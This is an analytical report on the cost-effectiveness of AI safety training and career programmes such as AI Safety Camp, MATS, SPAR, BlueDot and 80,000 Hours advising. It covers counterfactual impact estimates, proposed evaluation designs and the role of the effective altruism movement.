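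Holton and Yagudin settled on a range of 5–10% and were 70% confident in it. They combined this with two possible budgets for a camp of 100 people:

| Cost of the camp | Cost per new researcher if 10% convert | Cost per new researcher if 5% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The summary gives only the two middle values, $12,000 to $30,000. If the survey's lowest figure of 1.6% were right, each new researcher would have cost between $37,500 and $188,000.

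For comparison, they estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that a year of training for one person cost $53,000, and that a year of a researcher's work cost $80,000. Finding a new researcher through the camp looked much cheaper than either, but somebody then has to pay for that person's research. If the same donor pays, the camp is only the first expense, and the donor gains little unless the new researcher's work is better than the projects that would otherwise have received the money. If a university or company pays, the donor gets the later research at no extra cost.

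The weakest part of the study is how it classified the eight people. A first publication shows that somebody started doing research, but many applicants to an AI safety camp were already planning to. The method also misses anyone who went into policy, management or another job that doesn't lead to publications. The first error overstates the camp's effect and the second understates it, and nobody knows which is larger.

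Arb was not neutral either, because two of its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp. The report even names Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Sam Holton, who led the work, had no connection to the camp and had expected to find that it had changed almost nobody's path. The organisers could comment on a draft. Publishing the low estimates alongside the high ones makes the report more credible, but the eight names are still best read as a sympathetic evaluator's count.

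One reader thought that combining camps with different formats, leaders and participants made little sense. Holton replied that this was partly why the main estimate used only the three online camps. Another reader, who had attended in person, valued the encouragement to attempt research at all and guessed that this worked far better face to face. If so, results from the online camps may understate what the first, in-person camps achieved.

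The commenter also pointed out that the 2018 camp admitted about 80% of applicants, while MATS admitted only a few per cent. MATS selects people who already look promising. A programme that accepts most serious applicants reaches people MATS would reject, so its average results may look worse even if it changes more careers.

Kidd argued that MATS exists mainly to speed up people already heading for the field. Training a researcher takes a long time, many drop out, and good mentors are scarce. Without MATS, he thought, promising juniors would move to Berkeley on a grant and hope somebody answered their emails. An organiser of the camp replied that this was the wrong comparison for her programme, which takes people at every stage, including some with jobs who want to try research on the side.

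In early 2024, a MATS place cost $35,000, slightly more than Holton and Yagudin's upper middle estimate for adding a researcher through the camp. On those figures, even if every MATS fellow became a researcher only because of the programme, MATS would add fewer researchers per dollar than the camp. It could still be better value if its fellows became much better researchers or started work much sooner, but neither study measured those effects.

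The camp survived, and by 2026 it had still never received a grant from a major funder. Its estimate is now out of date. There were few other ways into the field in 2021, but people who miss the camp now can apply to dozens of programmes, so the share of participants who would never have become researchers without it is probably lower.

### SPAR and the expansion of Kairos

SPAR uses the same cheap, online approach on a much larger scale. Its participants work with a research mentor remotely, part time and without a stipend. The nonprofit Kairos started in mid-2024 and took over SPAR shortly afterwards. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, about five times the programme's size when it took over.

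In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos had three employees in January and 12 when it announced the grant. Only part of the money will go to SPAR, because Kairos also supports university groups, runs workshops for about 30 people at a time and plans an incubator for new organisations. Kairos intends to hire research managers to help SPAR's less experienced mentors, which should improve supervision but will raise the programme's costs.

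Kairos's public evidence is a count of about 80 former participants who now work full-time at what it considers core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked each match by hand. Kairos used a fairly strict definition of a suitable organisation and calls the number conservative. It doesn't say how many people it searched for, so readers can't work out what share of participants got such jobs. SPAR alone takes hundreds of people a round, so that share may be small.

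Kairos believes that its programmes deserve most of the credit for a large share of the 80 people entering the field. It surveys participants before and after its programmes. Many of the 80 had taken part in no other AI safety programme, so another fellowship can't explain why they entered the field, but people also enter because of books, friends or the news. Kairos reports that recent AI incidents have prompted many applications.

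Even at $60,000 per researcher, the highest cost in Holton and Yagudin's table, the $50 million grant would have to add more than 800 researchers, a much larger result than Kairos has published. Kairos may do more good through the organisations it helps start, or by finding people to run them, but it would need to show this separately.

Kairos now thinks its most promising participants, perhaps a tenth of those in SPAR, take five to nine months to start useful work, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. If that is right, it strengthens the case for early-career training under short AI timelines. Kairos attributes some of this speed to people taking bigger risks, such as leaving university, and they will bear the consequences if the work doesn't last.

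### How many would have joined anyway?

Most programmes report what happened to their participants, as these headline results show:

| Programme | Reported result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in alignment, transparency and security | Which jobs count and how MATS traced people |
| LASR Labs, a research programme for 12 to 16 people at a time | 90% of alumni have worked in AI safety or security | A published report behind the figure |
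| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates get impactful roles within six months | What makes a role impactful and how many graduates BlueDot counted |
| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time safety jobs | The total number of participants |

Better definitions would help, but even a perfect count would include people who would have entered the field without the programme. Because of selection effects, many of the people admitted to a fellowship that accepts 5% of its applicants would probably succeed even if it taught them nothing.

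Suppose a fellowship spends $50,000 on each of 100 people, or $5 million in total, and 80 of them later work in AI safety. The cost per additional researcher is $62,500 if none of those 80 would have done the same work without the fellowship, and higher if some would have.

| Would have joined anyway | Added by the fellowship | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $62,500 |
| 20 | 60 | $83,000 |
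| 50 | 30 | $167,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $500,000 |

The fellowship could truthfully advertise an 80% success rate in every row. Small errors in estimating how many people would have joined anyway also matter much more near the bottom of the table. If the number were 75 instead of 70, the cost per added researcher would double to $1 million.

The table understates the value of a programme like MATS because it doesn't count how much sooner fellows start work. Suppose 70 people would have joined the field anyway, but the fellowship brings each of them in six months earlier. That adds 35 years of work. If the ten people who would never have joined otherwise each contribute five years, they add another 50. The fellowship then produces 85 years of research at about $59,000 a year, compared with $100,000 a year without the earlier starts. Speed matters more if AI timelines are short, because short timelines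 reduce the years a new researcher can contribute but not the six months gained by starting earlier.

The table also overstates the programmes' benefit. It counts each added researcher as extra work done in the field, but some will take jobs that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled. If that were true of half the people in the third row, the cost per added researcher would rise from $167,000 to $333,000. Participants can't say how often this happens, because only employers know whom they would have hired instead.

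BlueDot's 2022 alignment course gives a rare indication of which row is realistic. Of its 342 participants, 18 worked roughly full time on AI safety at the start, and 123 did later. Of the 105 who joined the field, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believed most of them would not be in the field without the course.

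Those 20 people are about 6% of the participants, which is close to what Holton and Yagudin found for AI Safety Camp by a different method and far below the 36% who ended up in the field. Some of the other 85 might not have entered the field without the course, so 6% may be too low. But the comparison suggests that a programme's headline figure can be several times larger than the number of careers it changed.

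MATS's 2024 survey provides weaker evidence. In it, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. This shows that a lower stipend would still attract some good people, but not whether MATS helps them. Some critics emphasise the figure because people that keen would probably have found another way into the field, but the alumni may have been willing to work unpaid because they expected to gain a great deal from MATS.

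### Comparing fellows with near misses

The most practical way to measure a fellowship's effect is to compare people who narrowly got in with people who just missed out. Programmes already score their applicants. If a programme admits everyone with a score of 70 or more, applicants at 69 and 71 are probably about equally able and keen, so a large difference in their later careers is likely to come from the fellowship. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career science grants and start-up accelerators.

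A programme could do this with old records and without changing its admissions. A reasonable main outcome would be whether an applicant was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, because evaluators could check this from public profiles without a survey. The evaluators should publish the definition before looking at the results and classify each job without knowing who had been a fellow. Applicants supplied their data for a different purpose, so the programme would need their consent or another legal basis for using it.

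MATS has good material for such a comparison. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, roughly 120 got offers and another 63 went on a waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did in the programme.

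This suggests that chance plays a large part near the cut-off. But the ratings cover only people MATS admitted, who already resembled each other, so applications may be better at separating strong candidates from the whole pool than these numbers suggest. That would not undermine a comparison limited to applicants just above and just below the cut-off.

A harder problem is that many rejected applicants apply again. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15% of these returning applicants, compared with 6% of newcomers, so returning applicants made up nearly half of those ranked. Many applicants who narrowly miss a place will end up at MATS a year later, or at ERA or Pivotal. The comparison would then show how much MATS adds over the next-best option. That would help a donor decide whether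 to expand MATS, but it could understate the value of the fellowships as a group.

The result would also describe borderline fellows, who may not matter most. An ML4Good staff member expects the best three people in a class of 15 to do more good than the other 12 combined. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme could make most of its difference by helping weaker fellows, even if the strongest achieve more.

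Programmes could get a clearer answer by admitting borderline applicants by lottery, as an office could do with its desks. Mentors could list the people they would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could draw names from the list. By the usual statistical standards, about 40 people in each group would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 50%, as in the third row of the table above. Distinguishing 80% from 70% would take almost 300 in each group. One round at MATS could therefore detect a large effect, but detecting a small one would take several years of data or several programmes working together.

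Kidd opposes randomising a normal round. He thinks only a few years may remain before AI matches human abilities, so weaker fellows would waste mentors' time when it matters most. Mentors volunteer and could refuse to take people they had not chosen, and the most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are good reasons not to choose fellows by lottery from all applicants. They are much weaker objections to a lottery among people whom a mentor can't tell apart, and none applies to a study of past applicants.

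A lottery also raises a question of fairness, since an unlucky applicant might lose a chance that would have changed their career. Organisers could explain the lottery in advance and give those who lose a certificate showing that they met the standard. Organisers already use noisy scores to choose between similar applicants, without telling them so.

No major programme appears to have published either kind of study. In 2026, none of 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, ERA, Astra, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, had released a comparison of its participants with the applicants it turned away. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but has kept the investigations private. He also suggested that AI Safety Camp paid for an outside study because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded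 programmes had less reason to.

Evidence on these programmes may be starting to improve. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in 2026, including a response rate and the full cost of each outcome, and aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and applicants who agree to be included. Its main purpose is to help employers find candidates, but if enough programmes join, it could also show what happened to the people they rejected.

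## Does career advising change what people do?

A careers adviser may spend only an hour with someone, whereas a fellowship pays for months of work. Advising therefore reaches many more people for the same money, and could be worth its cost even if it changed only a few careers in a hundred, though an effect that small is hard to detect. 80,000 Hours has tried to measure its effect since its early years and has changed its method several times, once because an outside funder estimated that it had overstated its impact by a factor of two.

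### What careers services do

Written guides reach the most people, and each extra reader costs almost nothing to serve. The 80,000 Hours website had 6.6 million visits in 2024. The organisation also makes a podcast, and in 2025 it began making long videos about AI risk. The first video had 5.1 million views within a few months.

One-to-one calls are for people who want help with a particular decision. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Zac Kenton in the notes to its 2018 review. Kenton had planned on an academic career in theoretical physics, but became interested in AI safety through the effective altruism movement and then had an advising session. His adviser introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. He later took a research post at Oxford.

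The 80,000 Hours job board lists about 5,000 openings a year. Some are at AI companies, and critics dispute whether it should list those. 80,000 Hours also has headhunters, who work for employers. A hiring manager describes the role, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a headhunter refines the list. Introductory courses, such as BlueDot Impact's, teach people about AI safety before they choose a job in it. Coefficient Giving sends newcomers to both 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact.

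In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported how much its services had grown:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.15 million | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies listed | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |

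80,000 Hours' advising calls have not kept up with applications. Its advisers held about one call for every seven applications in 2024, and it has since raised its standard for accepting people. At the end of 2025 it had four advisers, who aimed to hold roughly 300 calls in the next quarter.

Much of 80,000 Hours' money pays for things other than advising. Its *Financial accounts* show a 2025 budget of $10.43 million, including $4.71 million for staff and $2.83 million for marketing. The organisation spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. It then found that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted, and decided to cut marketing to about $1 million a year.

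80,000 Hours had 50 staff by early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*, and 12 of them worked on advising, the job board and headhunting combined. If those services took a quarter of the 2024 budget, and all of that went on calls, each call would have cost about $2,000. The true cost of holding a call is probably lower, because the same team does other work, but the estimate leaves out most of the cost of attracting applicants.

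### The turn to AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it used to worry about seeming too focused on it. In 2019 a post on the EA Forum accused it of focusing only on recruiting people to AI safety. In early 2020 staff polled some active members of the movement, who thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as it really did. The organisation listed this as a mistake and began to promote a wider range of careers.

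Five years later, 80,000 Hours chose a focus close to the one it had disowned. It said its main reason was that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, could plausibly arrive by 2030 (80,000 Hours, 2025). It also thought people had limited time to influence AI before laws and norms settled. It kept its old articles online but largely stopped writing new ones on unrelated subjects, and it raised the standard for listing jobs outside AI. Its advising changed less because advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI.

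One reader was "deeply saddened" and argued that 80,000 Hours should have started the AI work under another name. The old service had 13 years of trust and search-engine rankings that a new project could not quickly match. It could also help people who were not ready to accept one view of the future, and some of them might work on reducing the risks from nuclear weapons or pandemics, which would matter even more if advanced AI was close.

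80,000 Hours replied that the real question was how to use its existing staff and website, and that a site giving equal space to many problems would misrepresent what its staff believed. This is a good answer on honesty, but it does not replace the lost service, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected.

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) kept its focus on AI, including the risks that a few people use AI to seize power or that someone uses it to make biological weapons. It mainly seeks able, altruistic people aged 18 to 45. Younger people change career more readily, but older people can often contribute sooner, and its career services try to reach both.

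Donors to AI safety should be careful with results from before 2025, because those results count people who entered many different fields. They may understate how many people the organisation now moves into AI safety, but they also come from a time when far fewer other programmes were recruiting for it.

### How 80,000 Hours has counted changed careers

80,000 Hours first measured its effect by counting the people who changed their plans because of it. In a survey analysed in early 2014, 63 of 206 respondents said it had significantly changed their plans, and about a third of those changes came from online material alone (80,000 Hours, 2014). 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports a total of 107 changes by December 2013, including cases from the organisation's coaching and other sources. A case counted if someone's plans had shifted by 20% and the shift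 was plausibly due to 80,000 Hours.

A simple count of career changes gives a student who changes course the same weight as someone who starts an important research job. 80,000 Hours therefore began to score each change by how much good it expected the change to do and how likely the change was to have happened anyway. By 2018 the scores were 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a change could also receive a negative score.

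- A score of 100 usually meant that someone had taken a promising job in a priority field, such as AI strategy research at Oxford or OpenAI, in large part because of 80,000 Hours.
- A score of 10 often meant roughly a 10% chance of reaching such a job, for example by starting graduate school with AI safety in mind.
- A score of 1 was meant to be worth about as much as one more typical member of Giving What We Can.

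80,000 Hours scored changes in people's career plans and added up the points, so two changes scored at 10 and one scored at 1 made 21 points. When Open Philanthropy (2017) considered a grant to the organization, 80,000 Hours staff estimated that each point had historically cost about £472 on average. Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation and later ran the FTX Future Fund, was fairly confident that at least half of the points represented something meaningful and valuable.

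Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the highest-scoring career changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave the organisation much less credit than it had given itself. Cotra estimated that it had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two, and five changes that had scored 100 or more fell below the new standard.

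80,000 Hours concluded in *Our mistakes* that it had been too ready to believe that changing a career was easy. Many of the people who changed careers already had ties to effective altruism, and the community might have helped them move without an adviser. Staff had also overvalued cases where they only sped up a change, because they ignored the skills and experience people would have gained in the meantime.

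80,000 Hours replaced the points in 2019 with two measures. One used detailed case studies to express the most valuable changes in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years, a unit similar to the QARY. 80,000 Hours' former evaluation lead later called it the closest he had come to a good single measure, but listed serious faults. It took hundreds of hours, and its results lagged years behind events. Scores varied between raters and when the same rater scored at different times, and outsiders could not check the private case studies. He preferred to weigh several kinds of evidence.

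The other, quicker measure counted people who had taken a different job or course of study and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without 80,000 Hours. In the organisation's 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said it had increased the good they did, and staff identified 266 who met this test. If the chance had been exactly 30% for each of them, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. Staff thought 19 of the 266 cases were especially impressive and another 69 moderately so.

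### Can people say what changed their careers?

People answering a survey like this have to remember a decision that may have taken years. 80,000 Hours found that about two years usually passed between someone first hearing of the organisation and making an important career change. By then the person has probably read other things, made friends in the field and attended events, and may give too much credit to the influence that is easiest to name. Others will have forgotten the article that first led them to consider a change, so poor memory can cause the survey to understate an influence as well as overstate it.

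People may also want to be kind when they say how much 80,000 Hours helped them. In the case studies, its staff asked them directly, and some of those people may have depended on the same staff for introductions. Advisees rated their calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness in 2024, but a call can be useful without changing where anyone works.

The way 80,000 Hours recruited people for its 2022 survey makes percentages even harder to use. It advertised widely and invited applicants it had rejected. But staff also emailed people whose career changes they had already scored and people who had said 80,000 Hours helped them get a job. Team leaders also wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced. Like Open Philanthropy's surveys of influences, the survey found success stories but cannot show what share of users had one.

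In the same survey, 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their careers. 80,000 Hours explained in 2018 why such overlaps make credit hard to divide. Suppose Sally would enter a field only if two organisations both helped her, one for 49 hours and the other for one hour. Each can truthfully claim that she would not have moved without it, so a donor who adds up their reports will count her twice. If either organisation's help would have been enough on its own, neither can make that claim, so neither gets any credit.

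The double counting among fellowships extends to advising, because 80,000 Hours' count of job-board placements includes fellowships such as MATS. To correct for it, a donor would need to follow the same people across programmes, since even honest counts from each organisation would overlap.

### What the latest figures show

80,000 Hours' recent evidence relies less on users' memories and more on employers. In early 2026, it reported that a survey of 91 organisations about its job board had identified around 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board supplied about 21% of the best candidates. Their typical satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, though the board was sending more weak applicants.

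The share of top candidates who came through the job board is more informative than the number of placements. Many people who found a job on the board could have found it on the employer's own website, and another applicant might have done the job equally well. An employer would probably notice losing a fifth of its best candidates. But half of the organisations gave no usable answer, and those that rely on the board may have been more willing to reply.

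Headhunting offers a stricter test, because employers know whom they were already considering. 80,000 Hours stopped the service in 2021, when early data suggested it was less cost-effective than advising. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because advanced AI might come soon, which would make filling a job that year worth more than advising a student. By mid-2025 it had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. In 15 recent cases, the employer hired someone whom it had not been considering and who had not applied by another route.

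The service has grown since. De Santis (2026) reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter and had placed more than 40 people since 2025. About half of the people eventually hired for the roles were never in the database, so headhunters could not have suggested them. Automation had cut the work per search from several hours to as little as five minutes, but staff went back to refining lists by hand because they thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were more valuable than many good ones.

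None of these figures measures how many advisees changed careers because of a call. Since 2025, 80,000 Hours has employed someone full time to measure its impact. It admits that its last full review would have been less positive if staff had spent longer on it.

### Smaller advisers and BlueDot's courses

When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, it pointed to Probably Good as an organisation that still gave advice across many causes. Successif's work is closer to what 80,000 Hours does now, since it helps experienced professionals move into work on AI risk.

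High Impact Professionals also works with people in mid-career, but on a wider range of causes. It reported more than 50 career transitions in 2025, mostly through its Impact Accelerator Program, with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It valued its year's work at $2.5 million, or 16.2 times its cost. That implies a cost of about $154,000, or roughly $3,000 per transition, ignoring the new donation pledges it also obtained. The organisation relies on many volunteer mentors, whose time is not in the budget, and the multiplier depends on its own estimate of what participants would have done otherwise.

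BlueDot Impact's courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part time over several weeks, so they require more commitment than a call and much less than a fellowship. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni. Its best published evidence is still the follow-up of its 2022 alignment course. The follow-up found that 105 people had entered the field, and BlueDot credited the course with 20 of them.

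*2022 AI alignment course*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a cost of £440 per student. For 342 students that makes about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20 people BlueDot claimed credit for. If it had claimed credit for all 105, the cost would have been about £1,400 each. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* bases the count of 20 on career plans that applicants wrote in 2022 and survey answers from 2024. The written plans are a strength because nobody had to remember them. But applicants who hadn't mentioned an AI safety career still chose a course on the subject, so some might have entered the field anyway.

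Some of BlueDot's students would probably have changed direction anyway, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and interest in AI rose sharply during the two years in which BlueDot followed them. BlueDot had also rejected about 108 of its 450 applicants. Their careers over the same two years would have given a rough idea of how many people changed direction because of AI news alone, although they were presumably weaker candidates.

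In a more recent estimate, 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. It supposes that the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, which would be equivalent to nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but it looks cautious compared with BlueDot's own figures for 2022, which credit the course with 19% of those who joined.

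### Paying people to change career

People may need money for living costs, as well as advice, while they retrain. Open Philanthropy gave money directly to individuals for this, and Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* records $7,486,651 in grants from 2022 to 2025. Applicants needed a plan to develop or change their career in a way that could help reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future, so the programme covered more than AI safety.

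The record gives only a total, not the number of recipients or what they did next. Holton and Yagudin estimated that a year of training for one person costs $53,000, and at that rate the money would have paid for about 140 years of training. This could be good value if most recipients would otherwise have stayed in unrelated jobs, but poor value if they had savings and had already decided to move.

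### What a trial could detect

Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two preregistered randomised trials of career advising in animal advocacy. One tested calls of about an hour, similar to those at 80,000 Hours, and the other tested a nine-week online course that ended with help in making a career plan. The organisation found tentative evidence that both did some good, but problems with how the trials ran make this evidence weaker than randomised trials usually provide. People interested in animal welfare may also respond differently from those considering AI safety, where there are more jobs and much more money.

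Estimates for BlueDot's course and AI Safety Camp suggest that programmes lasting weeks lead perhaps 5–10% of participants to enter AI safety who would not otherwise have done so. An hour's call probably does less on average, even if it matters a great deal to a few people. At $2,000 a call, each person added to the field would cost $200,000 if 1% of calls had this effect, and about $67,000 if 3% did. The lower cost would compare well with many fellowships, so a difference of two people in a hundred could decide whether a donor should expand advising.

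80,000 Hours advises enough people to test whether advising changes their careers. It already turns away most applicants, so it could choose among borderline ones by lottery without reducing the number of calls. Suppose 10% of these applicants would enter AI safety without advice. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 700 people in each group, advised and unadvised, or roughly seven months of calls at the current rate. Detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800 in each group and more than three years, by which time the AI safety job market could be very different.

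80,000 Hours could also run a cheaper, rougher comparison. Since raising its standard for accepting applicants, it has been rejecting people it would have advised a year or two earlier. It could use public profiles to compare their later careers with those of similar applicants it advised before the change, starting with people who applied shortly before and after it.

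## Does building the effective altruism movement still help AI safety?

Some people come to AI safety by asking which of the world's problems they should spend their career on, and choose AI after comparing it with malaria, factory farming and pandemics. Others start with AI itself, through a course or fellowship on its risks. Donors fund both routes, often from the same budget. Bergal lists among her team's biggest grantees both the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which builds the effective altruism movement, and specialist programmes such as MATS and BlueDot.

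The value of funding effective altruism groups depends on which causes the donor cares about. Suppose a university group costs $100,000 and leads ten members into careers that do a lot of good, three of them in AI safety. That is $10,000 per career for a donor who values every cause equally, but about $33,000 per career for one who values only AI safety. The second donor would do better to fund an AI safety group that costs the same and produces four researchers. For that donor, building the movement is worthwhile only if it finds people whom AI safety groups would miss, or if the people it finds do better work.

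### Who still builds the movement

Several organisations have shifted their focus from the effective altruism movement to the field of AI safety. Coefficient Giving's team dropped "effective altruism" from its name, 80,000 Hours turned to AI careers, and a fund for transformative AI replaced the Long-Term Future Fund.

CEA could have done the same. Its board was open to other strategies while it looked for a new chief executive, according to *Stewardship* (2025), by Zach Robinson and his chief of staff. Robinson, who took the job in February 2024, decided not to break up or rename the organisation. He argued in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024) that the movement should promote a way of comparing problems and let people reach their own answers. "EA is not AI safety," he wrote. After 80,000 Hours announced its new focus in 2025, CEA's chief of staff replied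 that CEA's approach had not changed.

In practice, "principles-first" means that CEA's conferences judge applicants partly on how well they understand and apply ideas such as impartiality, and that EA Forum moderators do not accept or reject posts based on their cause. But when CEA has to choose between causes, it gives AI safety the most attention, and Robinson expected that to continue.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, the part of CEA's EA Funds that makes grants to build the movement, adopted a similar policy. In its plan, the fund called its earlier focus "somewhat scattershot" and proposed to support research comparing causes, as well as communities that take such comparisons seriously. Jamie, a member of the fund's staff, later wrote in *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for* that it had more money than it needed for strong applications. In *Brief updates on EAIF*, another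 staff member wrote that they wanted a much better understanding of what it would mean for the movement to thrive, even though helping it thrive is the fund's purpose.

| Organisation | Main aim now | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team | Mostly AI safety | Over $150 million in grants, 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI safety | $10.4 million budget, 2025 |
| Transformative AI Fund | AI safety | About $1 million at its start, 2026 |
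| Centre for Effective Altruism | The movement | $21.8 million in operating costs, 2025 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | The movement | Considers grants from under $10,000 to over $500,000 |

Some of the money in the first row funds part of the fourth, so adding the rows would count it twice. CEA's figure comes from *Building sustainable momentum*, by Robinson and his chief of staff, which also reports that CEA's core staff grew from 42 to 66 during 2025. CEA costs about twice as much as 80,000 Hours.

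A commenter on Robinson's 2024 post doubted that a movement can stay open-minded about causes when its main funder is not. The work CEA can get funded affects who wants to work there, and so whose advice it takes. Robinson gives the example that CEA devoted its 2024 San Francisco Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities. CEA dropped the theme in 2025. The commenter suggested that funders who want to recruit people to one cause should say so, and should not judge organisers by the causes their members choose.

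### What the movement gives AI safety

Many people in AI safety once came through effective altruism. Bergal thinks the movement brought in many more of the people now doing important work in the field before 2023 than it does today. In her team's 2023 survey, the EA Global and EAGx conferences got about twice as many mentions as MATS, Redwood's bootcamps and an online AI safety course combined, though those programmes were still new.

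Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, took the older route into AI safety. During his physics doctorate, he helped organise an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland and moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter. He turned to AI after reading *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival. He ranks the student group as his biggest influence.

A friend spent years trying to interest Robinson in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, but Robinson thought it was a delusion of privileged technology workers. He then took a job at Open Philanthropy, where he worked on global health and farm animal welfare. His colleagues there shared his values, and many were vegans who gave away a tenth of their income. They changed his mind about AI after he argued with them about it. Nobody knows how common such cases are, and Robinson, as the head of CEA, is not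 a random example.

Shared values may matter more for grantmakers than for engineers. In Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere* (2026), Scott Alexander argued that the movement has plenty of new AI money but now lacks talented people with the right values to turn it into good results. He asked readers to host gatherings for students and listed 79 for that autumn, in 15 countries. An engineer can test a model's safeguards without sharing the donor's values. A grantmaker who directs tens of millions of dollars has to decide what matters most, often with little supervision, so a donor has more reason to care how that person thinks.

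People in the movement can also change their minds about AI. William MacAskill, one of its founders, has said this would be valuable if AI progress slowed down, if the problem attracted so much attention that extra people added little, or if the case for working on it turned out to be wrong. An AI safety group is badly placed to tell its members to work on something else. Robinson cites a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement, though the figure doesn't show whether arguments or friends persuaded them.

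### The case for recruiting directly

Even the movement's leaders want an AI safety field that is less dependent on it. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a meeting of the movement's central organisations rated statements about AI safety. They agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people who are not into effective altruism, and they also favoured doing most AI outreach without presenting the movement's ideas. These people had more reason than most to defend the movement's role. However, the organisers had chosen guests with branding and funding decisions in mind, so other leaders might have answered differently.

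Specialist programmes can recruit people who would not join a student discussion group about charity. Jacob Tsimerman's new institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to an Astral Codex Ten post. It can appeal to their skills and to their worry about what will be left for human mathematicians to do. AI is also constantly in the news, so fewer people need a philosophical argument to take its risks seriously.

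The effective altruism label has been a liability since FTX collapsed, and in 2026 it became a political one in the United States. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". Official Defense Department accounts posted slogans such as "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). A student who hopes to work on AI policy in Washington may reasonably hesitate to list an effective altruism fellowship on a CV.

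CEA had seen this reluctance before the memo. One applicant said she had avoided anything that would put the movement on her CV, until a joke post about people who hide their ties to it embarrassed her into applying. CEA also struggled to hire communications staff, partly because candidates were nervous about the brand. However, research in early 2025 found that people who had heard of effective altruism mostly viewed it favourably, but that was before the administration's attacks.

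Dropping the effective altruism name gives organisations limited protection from being associated with the movement. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation by a student newspaper, looked at two nonprofits that had supported an open letter from AI company employees. It linked them to the movement through their leaders' former jobs, their donors and even an account on the EA Forum. Some of these links are weak, but a group that takes money from the movement's donors will find it hard to avoid the association, and will look worse if it seems to have hidden the connection. Individuals benefit more, because someone who came to AI safety through a machine-learning course has no such history for a critic to find.

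### Is AI safety crowding out other causes?

People who joined the movement to work on poverty or animal welfare have the opposite complaint, that AI safety is taking it over. In 2023 MacAskill wrote that he was "pretty worried" about AI safety "eating EA", even though he wanted far more resources for AI safety. He thought the field was now big enough to have its own movement, as global health and animal welfare already did. Another commenter, who had chosen AI safety on effective altruist principles, replied that pushing out people who had made that choice would betray those principles, and wanted more investment in the movement's general ideas instead.

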